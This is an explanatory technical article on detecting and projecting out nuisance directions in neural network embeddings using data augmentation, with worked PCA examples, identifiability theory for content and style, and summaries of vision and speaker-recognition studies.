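# Finding nuisance directions in embeddings with data augmentation

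## Embeddings, augmentations and nuisance directions

A neural network turns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into lists of numbers that people can't read directly. One way to study these numbers is to alter the input slightly, in a way that should preserve its meaning, and record how they change. If the numbers change in the same way for many inputs, that change gives a direction in the space of those numbers that has more to do with lighting, framing or wording than with what the input is about. An engineer may choose to ignore or delete this candidate nuisance direction. The technique fails mainly when an alteration does change the meaning, or when the directions of largest change carry information that the task needs.

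### Embeddings and views

An embedding is the vector of numbers that represents an input at a chosen layer of a model, where a layer is one stage of the computation between input and output. The vector's length depends on the model. *Correcting Nuisance Variation using Wasserstein Distance* (2017) used a pre-trained network to convert each of the three colour channels in a microscope image of a cell into 64 numbers, then joined the three lists, so each image became a point in a 192-dimensional space. For language models, *Invariant Features in Language Models* (Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) used the vector at the last token of a prompt (a token is a word or a piece of one), because that vector draws on all the tokens before it. A single coordinate of an embedding seldom has a clear meaning. Directions are more useful because a simple classifier on top of the embedding divides the space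 with a flat boundary, and an input's label changes when its embedding crosses that boundary.

An augmentation alters an input in a way that is meant to leave its label or meaning unchanged, and each altered version is called a view. For example, a birdwatcher will still name the same species if a photograph of a bird is cropped a little, blurred, or given warmer colours. The term "augmentation" comes from model training, where engineers add synthetic versions of real examples to a dataset. *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* (2018) lists rotation, translation and added noise as typical in computer vision, and warns that naive training with augmented data makes a model robust only to the limited forms of variation in the enlarged dataset.

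The same alterations can also be used to probe a trained model. One runs the original and the altered input through the network and subtracts the original's embedding from the altered input's to get the displacement. For a blurred photograph of a bird, the displacement shows how far the blur moved the embedding and in which direction, while the classifier's output shows only whether the label changed. One can also check whether blurring moves the embeddings of other photographs in the same direction, even when no label changes.

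### Variance, covariance and principal components

Real embeddings have hundreds of dimensions or more, but two are enough for the arithmetic. Suppose that a toy network gives the bird photograph the embedding (10, 20), and that four views have these displacements:

| View | Displacement |
|---|---|
| warmer colours | (8, 6) |
| cooler colours | (−8, −6) |
| crop | (−3, 4) |
| blur | (3, −4) |

A direction can be represented by an arrow of length one. The variance along it is the average of the squared distances that the displacements extend along the arrow, after subtracting the mean, which is zero in this example. Along the horizontal axis, the displacements extend 8, −8, −3 and 3, so the variance is (64 + 64 + 9 + 9)/4 = 36.5. Along the vertical axis, it is 26. The direction can also be slanted. Along the arrow (0.8, 0.6), which points the way the warmer view moved, the displacements extend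 10, −10, 0 and 0, so the variance is 50.

Covariance measures how two coordinates vary together. One multiplies the two numbers in each displacement and averages the products: (48 + 48 − 12 − 12)/4 = 18. The positive sign means that the coordinates tend to rise and fall together, so on a graph the cloud of points leans up to the right. The covariance matrix holds the variances on its diagonal and the covariance off it:

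$$S = \begin{pmatrix} 36.5 & 18 \\ 18 & 26 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix gives the variance along any arrow $u$ of length one, through the formula $u^\top S u$.

Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction of greatest variance, then the direction of greatest variance perpendicular to it, and so on until no dimensions remain. These directions are the eigenvectors of $S$, the vectors that $S$ stretches without turning. In the toy case, the first component is (0.8, 0.6), with variance 50, and the second is (−0.6, 0.8), with variance 12.5, so the first accounts for 80% of the total variance. The first component corresponds to colour and the second to crop and blur, though in real data a component will rarely match one alteration so neatly.

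People usually use PCA to decide which directions to keep, on the assumption that variance measures the amount of information in a dataset (*Multi-Modal Medical Image Registration with Full or Partial Data*). When PCA is applied to displacements, a direction of large variance is one to distrust, because every displacement comes from an alteration that should not matter. This inference is only as reliable as the choice of alterations. It is most useful when a few directions account for most of the movement. For example, *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Robust Speech Recognition via Variational Autoencoder-Based Data Augmentation* (2017) applied PCA to vectors representing the non-linguistic side of recorded utterances, and the first few dimensions captured most of the variation.

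### Projecting out a direction

To project out a direction is to delete the part of an embedding that lies along it. Write the chosen directions, each of length one and perpendicular to the others, as the columns of a matrix $V$. The projection is

$$P = I - VV^\top$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. For an embedding $z$, the product $V^\top z$ gives the reach of $z$ along each chosen direction, multiplying by $V$ turns those reaches back into a vector, and the subtraction takes that vector away from $z$.

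With the colour direction (0.8, 0.6) as the only column of $V$, the original photograph's embedding becomes

$$Pz = \begin{pmatrix} 0.36 & -0.48 \\ -0.48 & 0.64 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 10 \\ 20 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -6 \\ 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The embedding (10, 20) has a component of 0.8 × 10 + 0.6 × 20 = 20 along the colour direction. The part along that direction is therefore (16, 12), and subtracting it leaves (−6, 8). The warmer view, (18, 26), and the cooler view, (2, 14), also become (−6, 8). Dasgupta and colleagues write this property as $P(z + v) = Pz$, where $v$ is a movement along nuisance directions. But the cropped view moves from (7, 24) to (−9, 12) and stays as far from the original as before, because its displacement was perpendicular to the direction removed.

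Now suppose a photograph of a different species had the embedding (26, 32). The projection also maps it to (−6, 8), so no classifier could tell the two birds apart from their projected embeddings. A projection that removes a colour cast also removes the difference between two species if that difference lies along the same direction.

### Nuisance and spurious features

Karam and Campbell (2009), in *Variability Compensated Support Vector Machines Applied to Speaker Verification*, divide the variability in a classification task into good and bad. In their task, checking whether a voice belongs to a given speaker, the good variability is the differences between speakers, and the bad is the differences between recordings of one speaker caused by the telephone channel or the language spoken. A system they discuss had an error rate of 5.0% when trained on one conversation from the speaker and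 2.9% when trained on three. They attribute the improvement to the information the extra conversations gave about how one person's recordings vary. Augmentation is an easy substitute when no repeat recordings exist, but somebody has to decide which variations to create.

A nuisance direction is a direction in embedding space along which embeddings vary for reasons irrelevant to the task. Whether a factor is a nuisance therefore depends on the task. Colour cast is a nuisance for identifying species, but it is content (a factor that determines the answer) for sorting photographs by time of day.

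People often run this idea together with that of a spurious feature, which is a feature that goes with the label in the data at hand but does not determine it. Whether a direction is a nuisance depends on why it varies. Whether it is spurious depends on how it lines up with the labels in a particular dataset. A direction can be either, both or neither, as four directions in a species classifier illustrate:

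- A direction follows the colour cast of the camera, and every species in the dataset has its share of every camera. It is a nuisance and nothing more.
- A direction follows water in the background, and most of the ducks are on ponds. The water is there because ducks live on it, so it does not vary for reasons irrelevant to species. Yet a duck on a lawn is still a duck. The direction is spurious without being a nuisance.
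- The colour cast again, but one photographer with a bluish lens took nearly all the pictures of gulls. The cast still has nothing to do with what a gull is, and now it predicts the label. It is both.
- A direction follows the shape of the bill, which helps to settle the species. It is neither.

*CouCE* (2026), on training networks to place similar images near each other, makes a similar distinction. It treats pose, viewpoint and lighting as nuisance and handles the background separately as a confounder, which usually means a factor tied to both the image and the label. It also shows how a nuisance can do harm, with a picture of a curled-up cat that matched best with other kinds of animals in the same pose, such as a dog. *Unsupervised Adversarial Invariance* does not separate nuisances from confounders. It splits an embedding into the information needed to predict the label and information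 irrelevant to that prediction. The water behind the ducks does not fit neatly into either part, since it helps predict the label but becomes unreliable when a duck is photographed on a lawn.

Displacements contain no labels, so on their own they cannot show that a feature is spurious. They reflect whatever the augmentations change. Blurring and recolouring leave the pond in the picture, so the embedding may barely move along the water direction, but a crop that removes the pond will shift it along that direction.

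### The procedure and the reasons for it

The method has five steps.

1. Choose alterations that should leave the answer to the task unchanged, and check that they do.
2. Measure the movement: compute the embeddings of the originals and of their views, and record the displacements.
3. Select directions, usually the leading principal components of the displacements.
4. Remove the selected directions by projecting them out of every embedding.
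5. Test, on inputs that played no part in the selection, whether the task has gained or lost.

Some people run only the first three steps and inspect the result to diagnose a model. They want to learn which alterations change its representation, how strongly, and whether the change overlaps with the directions that separate the classes. Others want to make a model more robust without retraining it. A projection is one matrix multiplication applied to a finished model, and selecting the directions requires no labels, so the method appeals to people who lack the resources to retrain the network or have no access to its training data.

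Kirti and Zylberberg (2026), in *Signal-Noise Factorization Isolates Nuisance Variation into Removable Subspaces*, used the procedure for both purposes on networks that sort images of blood cells into eight types. They applied 11 kinds of distortion at five strengths, recorded how the 512-dimensional embeddings moved, removed up to 50 leading directions, and passed the result to the original, frozen classifier. In one network, removing ten directions estimated on separate images raised accuracy on distorted test images from 60.9% to 69.3%. But they had trained that network with a penalty that discourages noise along the directions that carry the class. In a network with ordinary training, removing directions lowered accuracy, and removing more lowered it further. This fits their diagnosis that about 61% of the movement lay within the class-carrying directions in the ordinary network, compared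 with 16% in the specially trained one. The projection needed no retraining, but in this experiment it helped only where earlier training had already moved most of the nuisance variation out of the class-carrying directions.

### Origins

The idea predates today's deep networks. In the early 1990s Simard, Le Cun and Denker, in *Efficient Pattern Recognition Using a New Transformation Distance*, compared images of handwritten digits while discounting seven harmless changes, including shifts, rotation and changes in line thickness. A small change of each kind moves an image approximately along one direction in the space of pixel values, called a tangent vector. Simard, Le Cun and colleagues (1998), in *Transformation Invariance in Pattern Recognition*, write this approximation as $s(P, \alpha) \approx P + \alpha T$, where $P$ is the image, $\alpha$ the amount of change and $T$ the tangent vector.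 The tangent vectors of an image span a flat surface through it, and the tangent distance between two images is the shortest distance between their surfaces, so a slightly rotated 6 stays close to an upright one. On digits from US mail, matching each image to its nearest stored example gave 2.6% errors with tangent distance and 5.9% with ordinary distance. The approximation holds only for small changes, which is useful because enough rotation turns a 6 into a 9. Speaker recognition researchers faced a similar problem in the 2000s, because the recording channel (the microphone and telephone line) alters how a voice sounds. Kenny, Mihoubi and Dumouchel (2003), in *New MAP Estimators for Speaker Recognition*, used repeat recordings of the same people to estimate 50 "eigenchannels", the main directions in which recording conditions shift the model of a speaker. Adapting the speaker models along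 these directions gave 4.4% identification errors, compared with 8.8% for models trained on several recordings per speaker. They noted the similarity to deformable models in handwriting recognition. Solomonoff, Quillen and Campbell (2004), in *Channel compensation for SVM speaker recognition*, addressed the channel problem for support vector machines, another type of classifier. By 2008, a popular method called nuisance attribute projection used PCA to find the channel directions and then projected them out. Vesnicer and Mihelič (2008), in *The Likelihood Ratio Decision Criterion for Nuisance Attribute Projection*, thought it reasonable to expect only a few such directions, because a telephone line should not be able to turn one speaker into another.

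## What it means for content to stay fixed

The procedure assumes that altering an input does not change whatever determines the answer. For example, it assumes that sending speech over a telephone line does not change who the speaker is.

### Three claims about an augmentation

To state the assumption exactly, suppose that hidden factors generate each input. Let the vector $c$ hold the content and the vector $s$ the style, and write

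$$x = f(c, s)$$

where $f$ is the process that turns factors into an input, such as a camera photographing a bird in a certain light. An augmentation replaces the style and leaves the content exactly as it was:

$$\tilde x = f(c, \tilde s)$$

The same $f$ appears in both lines, so the augmented picture has to be one that the camera could have taken.

Nobody observes $c$, so people who choose augmentations seldom check this directly. They check something weaker, that the label has not changed. They may then rely on something stronger, that the encoder (the network that computes the embedding) gives the same values in the coordinates where it stores content. In rising order of strength, the claims are:

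- **The label claim.** The correct answer for $\tilde x$ is the correct answer for $x$.
- **The content claim.** The factors that determine the answer have the same values, so $\tilde c = c$.
- **The encoder claim.** The coordinates of the embedding that carry the content have the same values for $\tilde x$ as for $x$.

An alteration can preserve an image's label while changing its content. Suppose the task is to sort birds into long-billed and short-billed, with the dividing line at 4 cm. The content $c$ is the apparent length of the bill, and the style $s$ is the tint of the picture. An alteration that squeezes the picture shortens every bill by a sixth. A 6 cm bill becomes 5 cm, so its content changes but its label does not. A 4.5 cm bill becomes 3.75 cm, which changes its label too. A test using only curlews, whose bills are much longer than 4 cm, would miss this change of label.

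Suppose an alteration changes only the tint, and the encoder stores each picture as $(c + 0.5s,\ s)$, where $c$ describes the bill and $s$ the tint. A classifier uses the first coordinate to identify the bill, but that coordinate also depends on the tint. If $s$ rises by 2, the first coordinate rises by 1 although the bill hasn't changed, so the encoder claim fails even though the content claim holds.

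These failures have very different consequences for a projection. Every tint displacement is a multiple of (0.5, 1), and projecting out that direction turns the embedding into $(0.8c,\ -0.4c)$. This removes the tint and keeps the bill, though the old classifier then needs a threshold of 3.2 instead of 4. The squeezing displacements point along the first coordinate, and projecting that out leaves $(0,\ s)$, which keeps the tint but loses the bill.

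The procedure needs the content claim to be true, but it can sometimes repair a failure of the encoder claim. The repair worked in the toy example because the encoder had a second coordinate that held the tint separately. If the encoder had stored only the number $c + 0.5s$, nothing would have been left after the projection. Real networks can come close to this, as Kirti and Zylberberg's ordinary blood-cell network did.

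The gap between the label claim and the content claim appears in real images. Ilse, Tomczak and Forré (2020), in *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions*, trained classifiers on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven kinds of object, and found that random rotations sharply reduced accuracy. Rotating a picture of a giraffe doesn't change its label, but animals and people in pictures usually stand upright, and Ilse et al. argue that the classifier had been using this orientation to recognise them. They conclude that "label-preserving" is too loose a description of what a good augmentation does.

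### Block identification

Under certain conditions, training can make the encoder claim follow from the content claim. The main result comes from von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*. They study self-supervised learning, which trains an encoder without labels, typically to give similar embeddings to two views of the same input.

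Their model is the one above, with two refinements. First, each augmentation changes a random subset of the style factors, not necessarily all of them, since a colour shift has no reason to affect position. Second, style may depend on content. In one of their datasets, hares tend to take on the colours of their surroundings, as some real hares do. Most earlier results of this kind required the hidden factors to be independent of one another, which is not true in this dataset.

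They also use "content" to mean whatever stays the same across all views, regardless of any task. This matches content in the sense of "what determines the answer" only if the augmentations change every irrelevant factor and no relevant one.

The proof needs the following conditions:

- The process $f$ is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so an image determines its factors completely.
- The factors have a smooth probability density that is positive almost everywhere, so there are no large gaps in the combinations that occur.
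- Every style factor has some chance of changing, and when a group of factors changes, it can take any combination of values in a small neighbourhood of the present one.
- The number of content factors, $n_c$, is known.

Given these, consider an encoder $g$ that outputs $n_c$ numbers between 0 and 1, and train it to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert g(x) - g(\tilde x)\rVert^2 - H(g(x))$$

The first term is the average squared distance between the embeddings of two views. An encoder could make it zero by giving every image the same embedding, which would be useless. The second term prevents this by subtracting the entropy $H$, which measures how widely the embeddings spread over the available space, so a wider spread lowers the loss.

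The theorem is that any smooth encoder that reaches the minimum block-identifies the content, meaning that its output is $\hat c = h(c)$ for some invertible function $h$. Since $h$ depends only on $c$ and is invertible, the output contains all of the content and none of the style. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the encoder separates the content factors from each other, because $h$ may mix them. If the content consists of bill length and wing length, for example, the encoder may store their sum and difference, or some nonlinear mixture of the two.

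The first of the proof's three steps finds the minimum of the objective. An encoder can reach it by extracting the true content and stretching it to fill the unit cube evenly. This encoder maps all views of an image to the same point, which makes the first term zero, and an even spread has the highest possible entropy, so no encoder can do better. Every other minimiser must therefore also map all views of an image to the same point and fill the cube evenly.

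The second step rules out style by contradiction. Suppose the output of some minimiser depended on a style factor. Because the functions involved are smooth, the output would depend on that factor throughout some small region. The third condition guarantees that augmentations sometimes change the style within this region, which would give the two views different embeddings. At the minimum the embeddings must be equal, so the output depends on content alone.

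The last step shows that $h$ is invertible. A smooth function that maps the content distribution to a uniform distribution on a cube of the same dimension cannot map two different contents to the same point, by a result from earlier work.

Contrastive learning pulls together views of one image and pushes apart views of different images. Its best-known loss, InfoNCE, approaches the objective above as the number of comparison images grows. The theorem therefore helps explain why SimCLR, a contrastive method that relies on crops and colour distortion, produces embeddings that work well for recognising objects.

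The theorem has two limits for anyone looking for nuisance directions. First, at a perfect minimum, the views of an image have the same embedding, so the displacements are zero and there is nothing to project out. Any measured displacement must come from imperfect training, from augmentations not used in training, or from a layer or model that the theorem does not cover. Second, the theorem concerns only what information the embedding contains, so it gives no reason to expect that any style left in a real embedding will lie along a few fixed directions, as projection requires.

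A test on synthetic data supports the theorem. Von Kügelgen and colleagues generated data by mixing five content and five style factors with a small neural network, then trained an encoder on it with InfoNCE. They tried to predict each factor from the embedding and scored the predictions with $R^2$, the share of a factor's variation that the prediction accounts for. Content scored between 0.98 and 1.00 in every setting. Style scored 0.07 when all the factors were independent and 0.80 when style depended on content. A high style score doesn't necessarily mean that the encoder stored style, because a probe can predict style from content when the two are related, just as you can guess a hare's colour from its surroundings if the two match.

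The embedding's size also affects what it encodes. When it had fewer dimensions than the number of content factors, $n_c$, it stored a mixture of some of the content. When it had more, the extra dimensions encoded style, because that also raises the entropy. Engineers who train on real images do not know $n_c$, so some style will probably remain even when every other condition holds.

### What each augmentation kept and lost

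Real augmentations act on pixels, not on the factors behind a photograph, which nobody has access to. To study this gap, von Kügelgen and colleagues built Causal3DIdent, a set of computer-rendered images of seven kinds of object, including a teapot, a hare and a dragon. In each scene, ten numbers set the position and rotation of the object, the position of a spotlight, and the hues of the object, spotlight and background. Because they rendered the scenes themselves, they could produce views either by altering the finished image, as an engineer would, or by changing chosen factors and rendering the scene again. The second method satisfies the assumption by construction.

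They trained an encoder on each kind of view and measured how well its embedding predicted each factor. A score near 1 means the encoder kept the factor. Guessing among the seven classes would score about 0.14.

| How the views arose | Class | Object position | Object hue | Background hue | Object rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour distortion | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| New hues, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
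| Small crops | 0.14 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| New positions, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.16 | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.29 |
| Image rotation | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| New rotations, rendered again | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Small crops and colour distortion | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.56 |

A choice of augmentation can go wrong by leaving some style unchanged, which the encoder then keeps as content, or by changing some content, which the encoder then loses. The small crops did both. They never changed the colour of the background, so the encoder preserved background hue perfectly. They did change where the object appears, so the encoder lost its position. Losing position helps if the task is to name the object, but it makes the embedding useless for locating it.

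The class column fits the theory less well. Cropping a picture of a teapot does not change its class, so the embedding should have kept the class, yet with small crops the class was predicted no better than by guessing. The encoder had learned a shortcut, because background hue alone was enough to match two views of the same picture. Adding colour distortion removed the shortcut, and the class score rose to 1.00. When views came from rendering the scene again, the embedding kept the class every time.

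Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference. Colour distortion produces combinations of colours that the renderer cannot, because it has only one hue setting per item, so the altered images fall outside the model. Altering an image also tends to change several factors together, which may break the condition that changed factors can take any nearby combination of values. For instance, rotating the image changes the object's position as well as its rotation. The theorem also describes a perfect optimum with unlimited data, which no training run reaches. They advise particular caution in medical imaging, where someone might unwittingly class an important factor as style.

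The same two errors affect a projection, though unequally. If no augmentation changes the background, PCA has no reason to select the background direction, and the model keeps whatever dependence on the background it had before. The projection has failed to help. If an augmentation changes content, the content direction enters the displacements and the projection may delete it, which leaves the model worse than it was. Anyone who is unsure whether a factor matters therefore risks less by leaving it alone. (Contrastive training offers no such safe side, as the untouched background hue showed when it crowded out the class.)

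Keeping some true style may also be useful. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that style may correlate with the answer and help to predict it. Discarding style helps when that correlation may change or reverse after training.

### Augmentation as an intervention

The assumption that $c$ stays fixed while $s$ changes can be read causally. Replacing $s$ with $\tilde s$ is an intervention on style, meaning that it sets style from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. The augmented picture is then a counterfactual. It shows, for example, what the photograph would have looked like if the light had been different and everything else the same. This reading allows content to influence style but requires that style not influence content, since otherwise the content would have changed in response.

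Ilse and colleagues use this reading to explain how augmentation weakens spurious features. In photographs, cows mostly appear in pastures and camels in deserts, because the country where the photograph was taken influences both the animal and the landscape. A real intervention to break this link would require moving a cow to the desert or sand to the pasture. Randomly changing the picture's colours is an easier way to imitate this. It makes the colour of the ground independent of the animal, so a classifier trained on the altered pictures learns to rely less on ground colour.

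For the imitation to be exact, altering the finished picture must give the same result as changing the world and then taking the picture. In the notation used above, with $\mathrm{do}(s)$ for an intervention on style, the requirement is

$$\mathrm{aug}(f(c, s)) = f(c, \mathrm{do}(s))$$

Intervention-augmentation equivariance requires that augmenting an image have the same effect as changing the scene itself. This is hard to satisfy. A warm filter is meant to imitate warm light, but it reddens both a bird and the distant hills behind it, while a warm lamp would redden only the bird. The image rotations in Causal3DIdent also failed to meet the condition, because rotating a picture of a teapot is different from rotating the teapot.

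Ilse and colleagues concede that one usually cannot verify the condition in practice. An augmentation may change only some of the style features, or it may change content features. They tested how much this matters with synthetic data in which five features depended on the domain (the setting the data come from) and five on the answer. When they added strong random noise to all five domain features, a linear model predicted as well on new domains as one trained without those features. When they also added noise to some of the features that depend on the answer, errors rose. The model still did better than one trained without augmentation, as long as the noise covered at least three of the domain features.

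An imperfect augmentation can thus still be useful in training, which balances its benefits against its harms. Projection includes no such balancing, so the same imperfection is more harmful there.

Akbar, Kilbertus and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Causal Effect Estimation using Outcome Invariant Data Augmentation*, ask for less. They drop the hidden content and style and work with the function $f_Y$ that gives the true outcome for an input. An augmentation $T$ qualifies if

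$$f_Y(T(x)) = f_Y(x) \quad \text{for every input } x$$

This condition resembles the label claim but adds the important word "every". Squeezing bills meets the condition for the curlew but fails it at 4.5 cm, so it does not qualify. When the condition holds, they show that the augmented data have exactly the same distribution as data from a world where someone had intervened on the process that generates the inputs.

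For a linear model with normally distributed variables, they then prove that such an augmentation never increases the bias introduced by a hidden common cause, and that it reduces the bias only if it moves the inputs along spurious features. In the example of ducks on ponds, recolouring the plumage would not change the bias, because the link between ducks and water would remain, so the augmentation would have to alter the water instead.

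In a simulation with 32-dimensional inputs, Akbar and colleagues added noise along the 31 directions that do not affect the outcome, and stronger noise brought the estimate closer to the true function. But they acknowledge that they could construct those directions only because they already knew the function. Someone searching for nuisance directions does not know it, and has to rely on choosing augmentations that seem harmless. Akbar and colleagues leave cases where an augmentation slightly changes the outcome to future work.

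### Shifts that training did not cover

Even if an encoder ignores all its training augmentations, its inputs will vary in ways that none of them imitated. *Stable and Causal Inference for Discriminative Self-supervised Deep Visual Representations* (Yang, Li and Chen, 2023) presents a theory of what happens then and a correction that doesn't require retraining the encoder.

The theory has two parts. They first argue that a self-supervised encoder recovers the true factors $z$ up to an orthogonal matrix $A$, so that the embedding is $Az$. If an augmentation shifts the factors by $\delta z$, and training has made the two views coincide, then $Az = A(z + \delta z)$, and therefore

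$$A\,\delta z = 0$$

On this account, training cancels the shifts that the augmentations produce. A new kind of shift, such as an unfamiliar viewing angle, has $A\,\delta z \neq 0$, so it moves the embedding and disrupts the classifier's predictions.

The two parts contradict each other if $A$ is a square orthogonal matrix. Such a matrix satisfies $A^\top A = I$, so

$$\lVert A\,\delta z\rVert^2 = \delta z^\top A^\top A\,\delta z = \lVert \delta z\rVert^2$$

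An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors and preserves their length. For example, the matrix with rows (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) sends the shift (3, 4), of length 5, to (4.8, 1.4), also of length 5. Because an orthogonal matrix preserves length, it sends only the zero shift to zero. The projection $P$ that removed the colour cast from the bird's embedding flattens the plane onto a line and sends some non-zero shifts to zero, so it is not orthogonal.

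The derivation by Yang and colleagues relies on two assumptions that cannot both hold for a nonzero shift. To show that $A$ is orthogonal, they assume that the encoder preserves the angles between the factors of different views, which keeps different views apart. To show that $A\,\delta z = 0$, they assume that different views map to the same point. A matrix with fewer rows than columns could cancel some shifts, but it would no longer preserve all the angles, so the argument for orthogonality would fail. This leaves the weaker idea that training reduces an encoder's response to the augmentations used in training but offers no such protection against other changes.

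Their experiments do not depend on the flawed step. They used Causal3DIdent again and removed the extreme values of eight factors from the training data, including the object's rotation angles and the three hues. After training an encoder and a linear classifier, they found, for each test image, the five most similar images in which one factor had a value absent from the training data. For SimCLR, accuracy fell by about 20% and the score for the correct class by about 30%. Shifting more factors at once made the drops larger. These figures are worst cases, based on the lowest result among the five images each time. They also report that the overall difference between values seen and not seen in training was comparatively small.

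One of the two remedies tested keeps only the embedding dimensions that contribute most to the correct class. With the top 90% of the dimensions, accuracy fell only slightly even when all eight factors had shifted. But the ranking uses the correct class and the unshifted partner of each image, and a system in use would have neither.

The other remedy is a learned linear correction. They paired each training image with a similar one in which one factor had an unfamiliar value, and trained a linear layer $L$ to predict the difference between the two embeddings from the shifted embedding alone. At test time they replaced every embedding $z$ with $z + L(z)$. Projecting out nuisance directions has the same form, with $L(z) = -VV^\top z$, but there PCA chooses the directions, while this layer learns whatever linear change best undoes the shift.

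On shifted images, the correction raised SimCLR's accuracy from 0.833 to 0.889. Accuracy on unshifted images was 0.996, so the correction recovered about a third of the loss. The gains for four other training methods ranged from 0.9 points for SimSiam, which had lost the least, to 4.9 points for MoCo. Accuracy on unshifted images stayed the same or rose slightly.

The gains were smaller on real photographs. ObjectNet is a collection of pictures that show objects at odd angles and against odd backgrounds, and encoders trained on ordinary photographs do badly on it. Yang and colleagues learned the correction from synthetic images in which they pasted objects onto backgrounds and varied one property at a time. SimCLR started at 10.12%:

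| Property varied | SimCLR accuracy on ObjectNet |
|---|---|
| None (no correction) | 10.12% |
| Location | 10.35% |
| Rotation | 12.04% |
| Background | 12.34% |
| Texture | 12.79% |

Varying the location helped least, which the researchers expected because this type of network already tolerates changes of position. Even the best correction left about 87% of the answers wrong, and training it for longer gave worse results. The researchers also list as a limitation that the correction needs examples of the particular shift that will cause trouble, so somebody has to know in advance what will change.

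### Content that fluctuates around a stable mean

All the accounts so far require an augmentation to leave content exactly as it was, or at least not to change the outcome. *Variance Fingerprints* (Smith, 2026) relaxes this requirement by letting content vary between views, provided that its average over an input's views matches the original content. For example, if an augmentation randomly jitters the position of a small shape, the position differs slightly in each view, but the average position is still the one in the original image.

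The purpose of letting content change between views is to undo the mixing of content variables that block identification permits. Suppose that the content is the horizontal position $p$ and the vertical position $q$ of a shape. One encoder stores $p$ and $q$, and another stores the sum $(p+q)/\sqrt{2}$ and the difference $(p-q)/\sqrt{2}$. Both hold the same information, so if the content never changes between views, comparing the views cannot distinguish the two encoders.

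Now let the position jitter, independently in the two directions, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$. The covariance matrix of the sum and the difference is

$$\frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix} \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 & \sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2 \\ \sigma_1^2 - \sigma_2^2 & \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 \end{pmatrix}$$

If both variances are 4, the sum and the difference have zero covariance and look as independent as the true positions. If the variances are 4 and 16, the covariance is (4 − 16)/2 = −6, so the mixture can be detected. But the ratio of the variances also has to differ between images. If the vertical variance were four times the horizontal one in every image, an encoder could halve the vertical scale to make the variances equal, then mix the two positions undetected.

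Smith arranges this by giving each image a strength $s_i$ (the $s$ does not stand for style), which stays the same for all its views. If the horizontal variance is $e^{s_i}$ and the vertical variance is $e^{2s_i}$, an image with strength 0 has variances 1 and 1, and an image with strength $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$ has variances 4 and 16. No single mixture can look independent for both images. The "variance fingerprints" of the title are the rates at which the logarithms of the variances change with the strength, here 1 and 2.

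The paper proves that factors with different fingerprints can be told apart, although their order, scale and starting point remain undetermined. Factors that share a fingerprint remain mixed. The proof assumes that the content of each image varies according to independent normal distributions, that the image determines the factors, and that the images cover enough combinations of average content and strength.

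Varying the augmentation strengths distinguishes encoders that would otherwise fit equally well. Recording the strengths makes this variation easier to use. Without the record, a learner has to estimate separate variances for each image, and two or four views are too few to estimate a variance well. With it, the learner can use all the images to fit one rule for how variance changes with strength. In a synthetic test with four views per image, pooling the images this way reduced the recovery error from 0.0749 to 0.0122, where 0 is perfect. The pooling failed when the variances changed independently of the recorded strengths.

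On dSprites, a set of simple black-and-white shapes, the augmentations shifted each shape horizontally or vertically or changed its size. The average correlation between the learned coordinates and the true factors was 0.837 when the augmentation strength was the same for every image and 0.932 when it varied moderately. The score for predicting the factors from the whole embedding changed little, from 0.881 to 0.848, so the gain came from how the encoder arranged the information. At the largest variation tested, both measures fell sharply, to 0.579 and 0.394. The augmentations also get stronger as the variation increases, so the experiment cannot show which of the two caused the drop.

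Smith gave the learner a lot of help, building each augmentation to change one known factor and supplying the recorded strengths. The dSprites learner still had to discover which strength matched which coordinate. In another experiment, on the hues of rendered scenes, Smith specified this matching too, and the hues separated only imperfectly. Smith did not test natural photographs, for which nobody has a list of the factors or an augmentation made to fit each one.

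The relaxed assumption also makes nuisance directions harder to find. In the dSprites experiment, position is content, and the augmentations deliberately change it. PCA on the displacements of those views would therefore tend to rank the position directions near the top, and projecting them out would delete factors that the encoder is supposed to learn. When content fluctuates, the average embedding over many views can still represent the content fairly well, but a large displacement is no longer evidence of nuisance.

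## Choosing transformations and checking that they preserve meaning

A large shift in an embedding indicates a nuisance direction only if the transformation that caused it preserves the content that matters for the task. Making an image's colours warmer doesn't change whether it shows a giraffe, but it can make a yellow flower look orange, and petal colour may be the only way to tell two species apart.

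More labelled data would not remove the need to choose transformations. In *Nuisances via Negativa*, Puli, Joshi and colleagues (2022) studied classifiers that rely on spurious features, such as the grass behind a cow. They proved that for any learning algorithm, there is a family of settings where a good predictor reaches 90% accuracy in every setting, but the algorithm, trained on data from one setting, does no better than chance in another. The proof constructs two families that share one dataset, but no single model can do well in both. The dataset isn't enough to tell which family it came from, so somebody has to add outside knowledge. In the search for nuisance directions, researchers supply that knowledge by choosing the transformations.

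### Colour and rotation

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *What Should Not Be Contrastive in Contrastive Learning*, measured how training with rotated images affects two tasks. They trained encoders with MoCo, a contrastive method, on about 125,000 photographs of 100 kinds of object. Some encoders also saw the photographs turned by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and learned to give the turned versions similar embeddings. Xiao and colleagues then froze each encoder and trained simple classifiers on its embeddings. Training with rotation lowered accuracy at naming the object from 81.0% to 79.4%, and accuracy at telling which way the picture had been turned from 61.1% to 43.3%. The second loss would not matter for aerial photographs, which have no natural top, but it would matter for software that has to display holiday pictures the right way up. They described a similar split for colour, where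 ignoring it generally seemed to help with broad animal categories but could hurt with many kinds of flower and bird.

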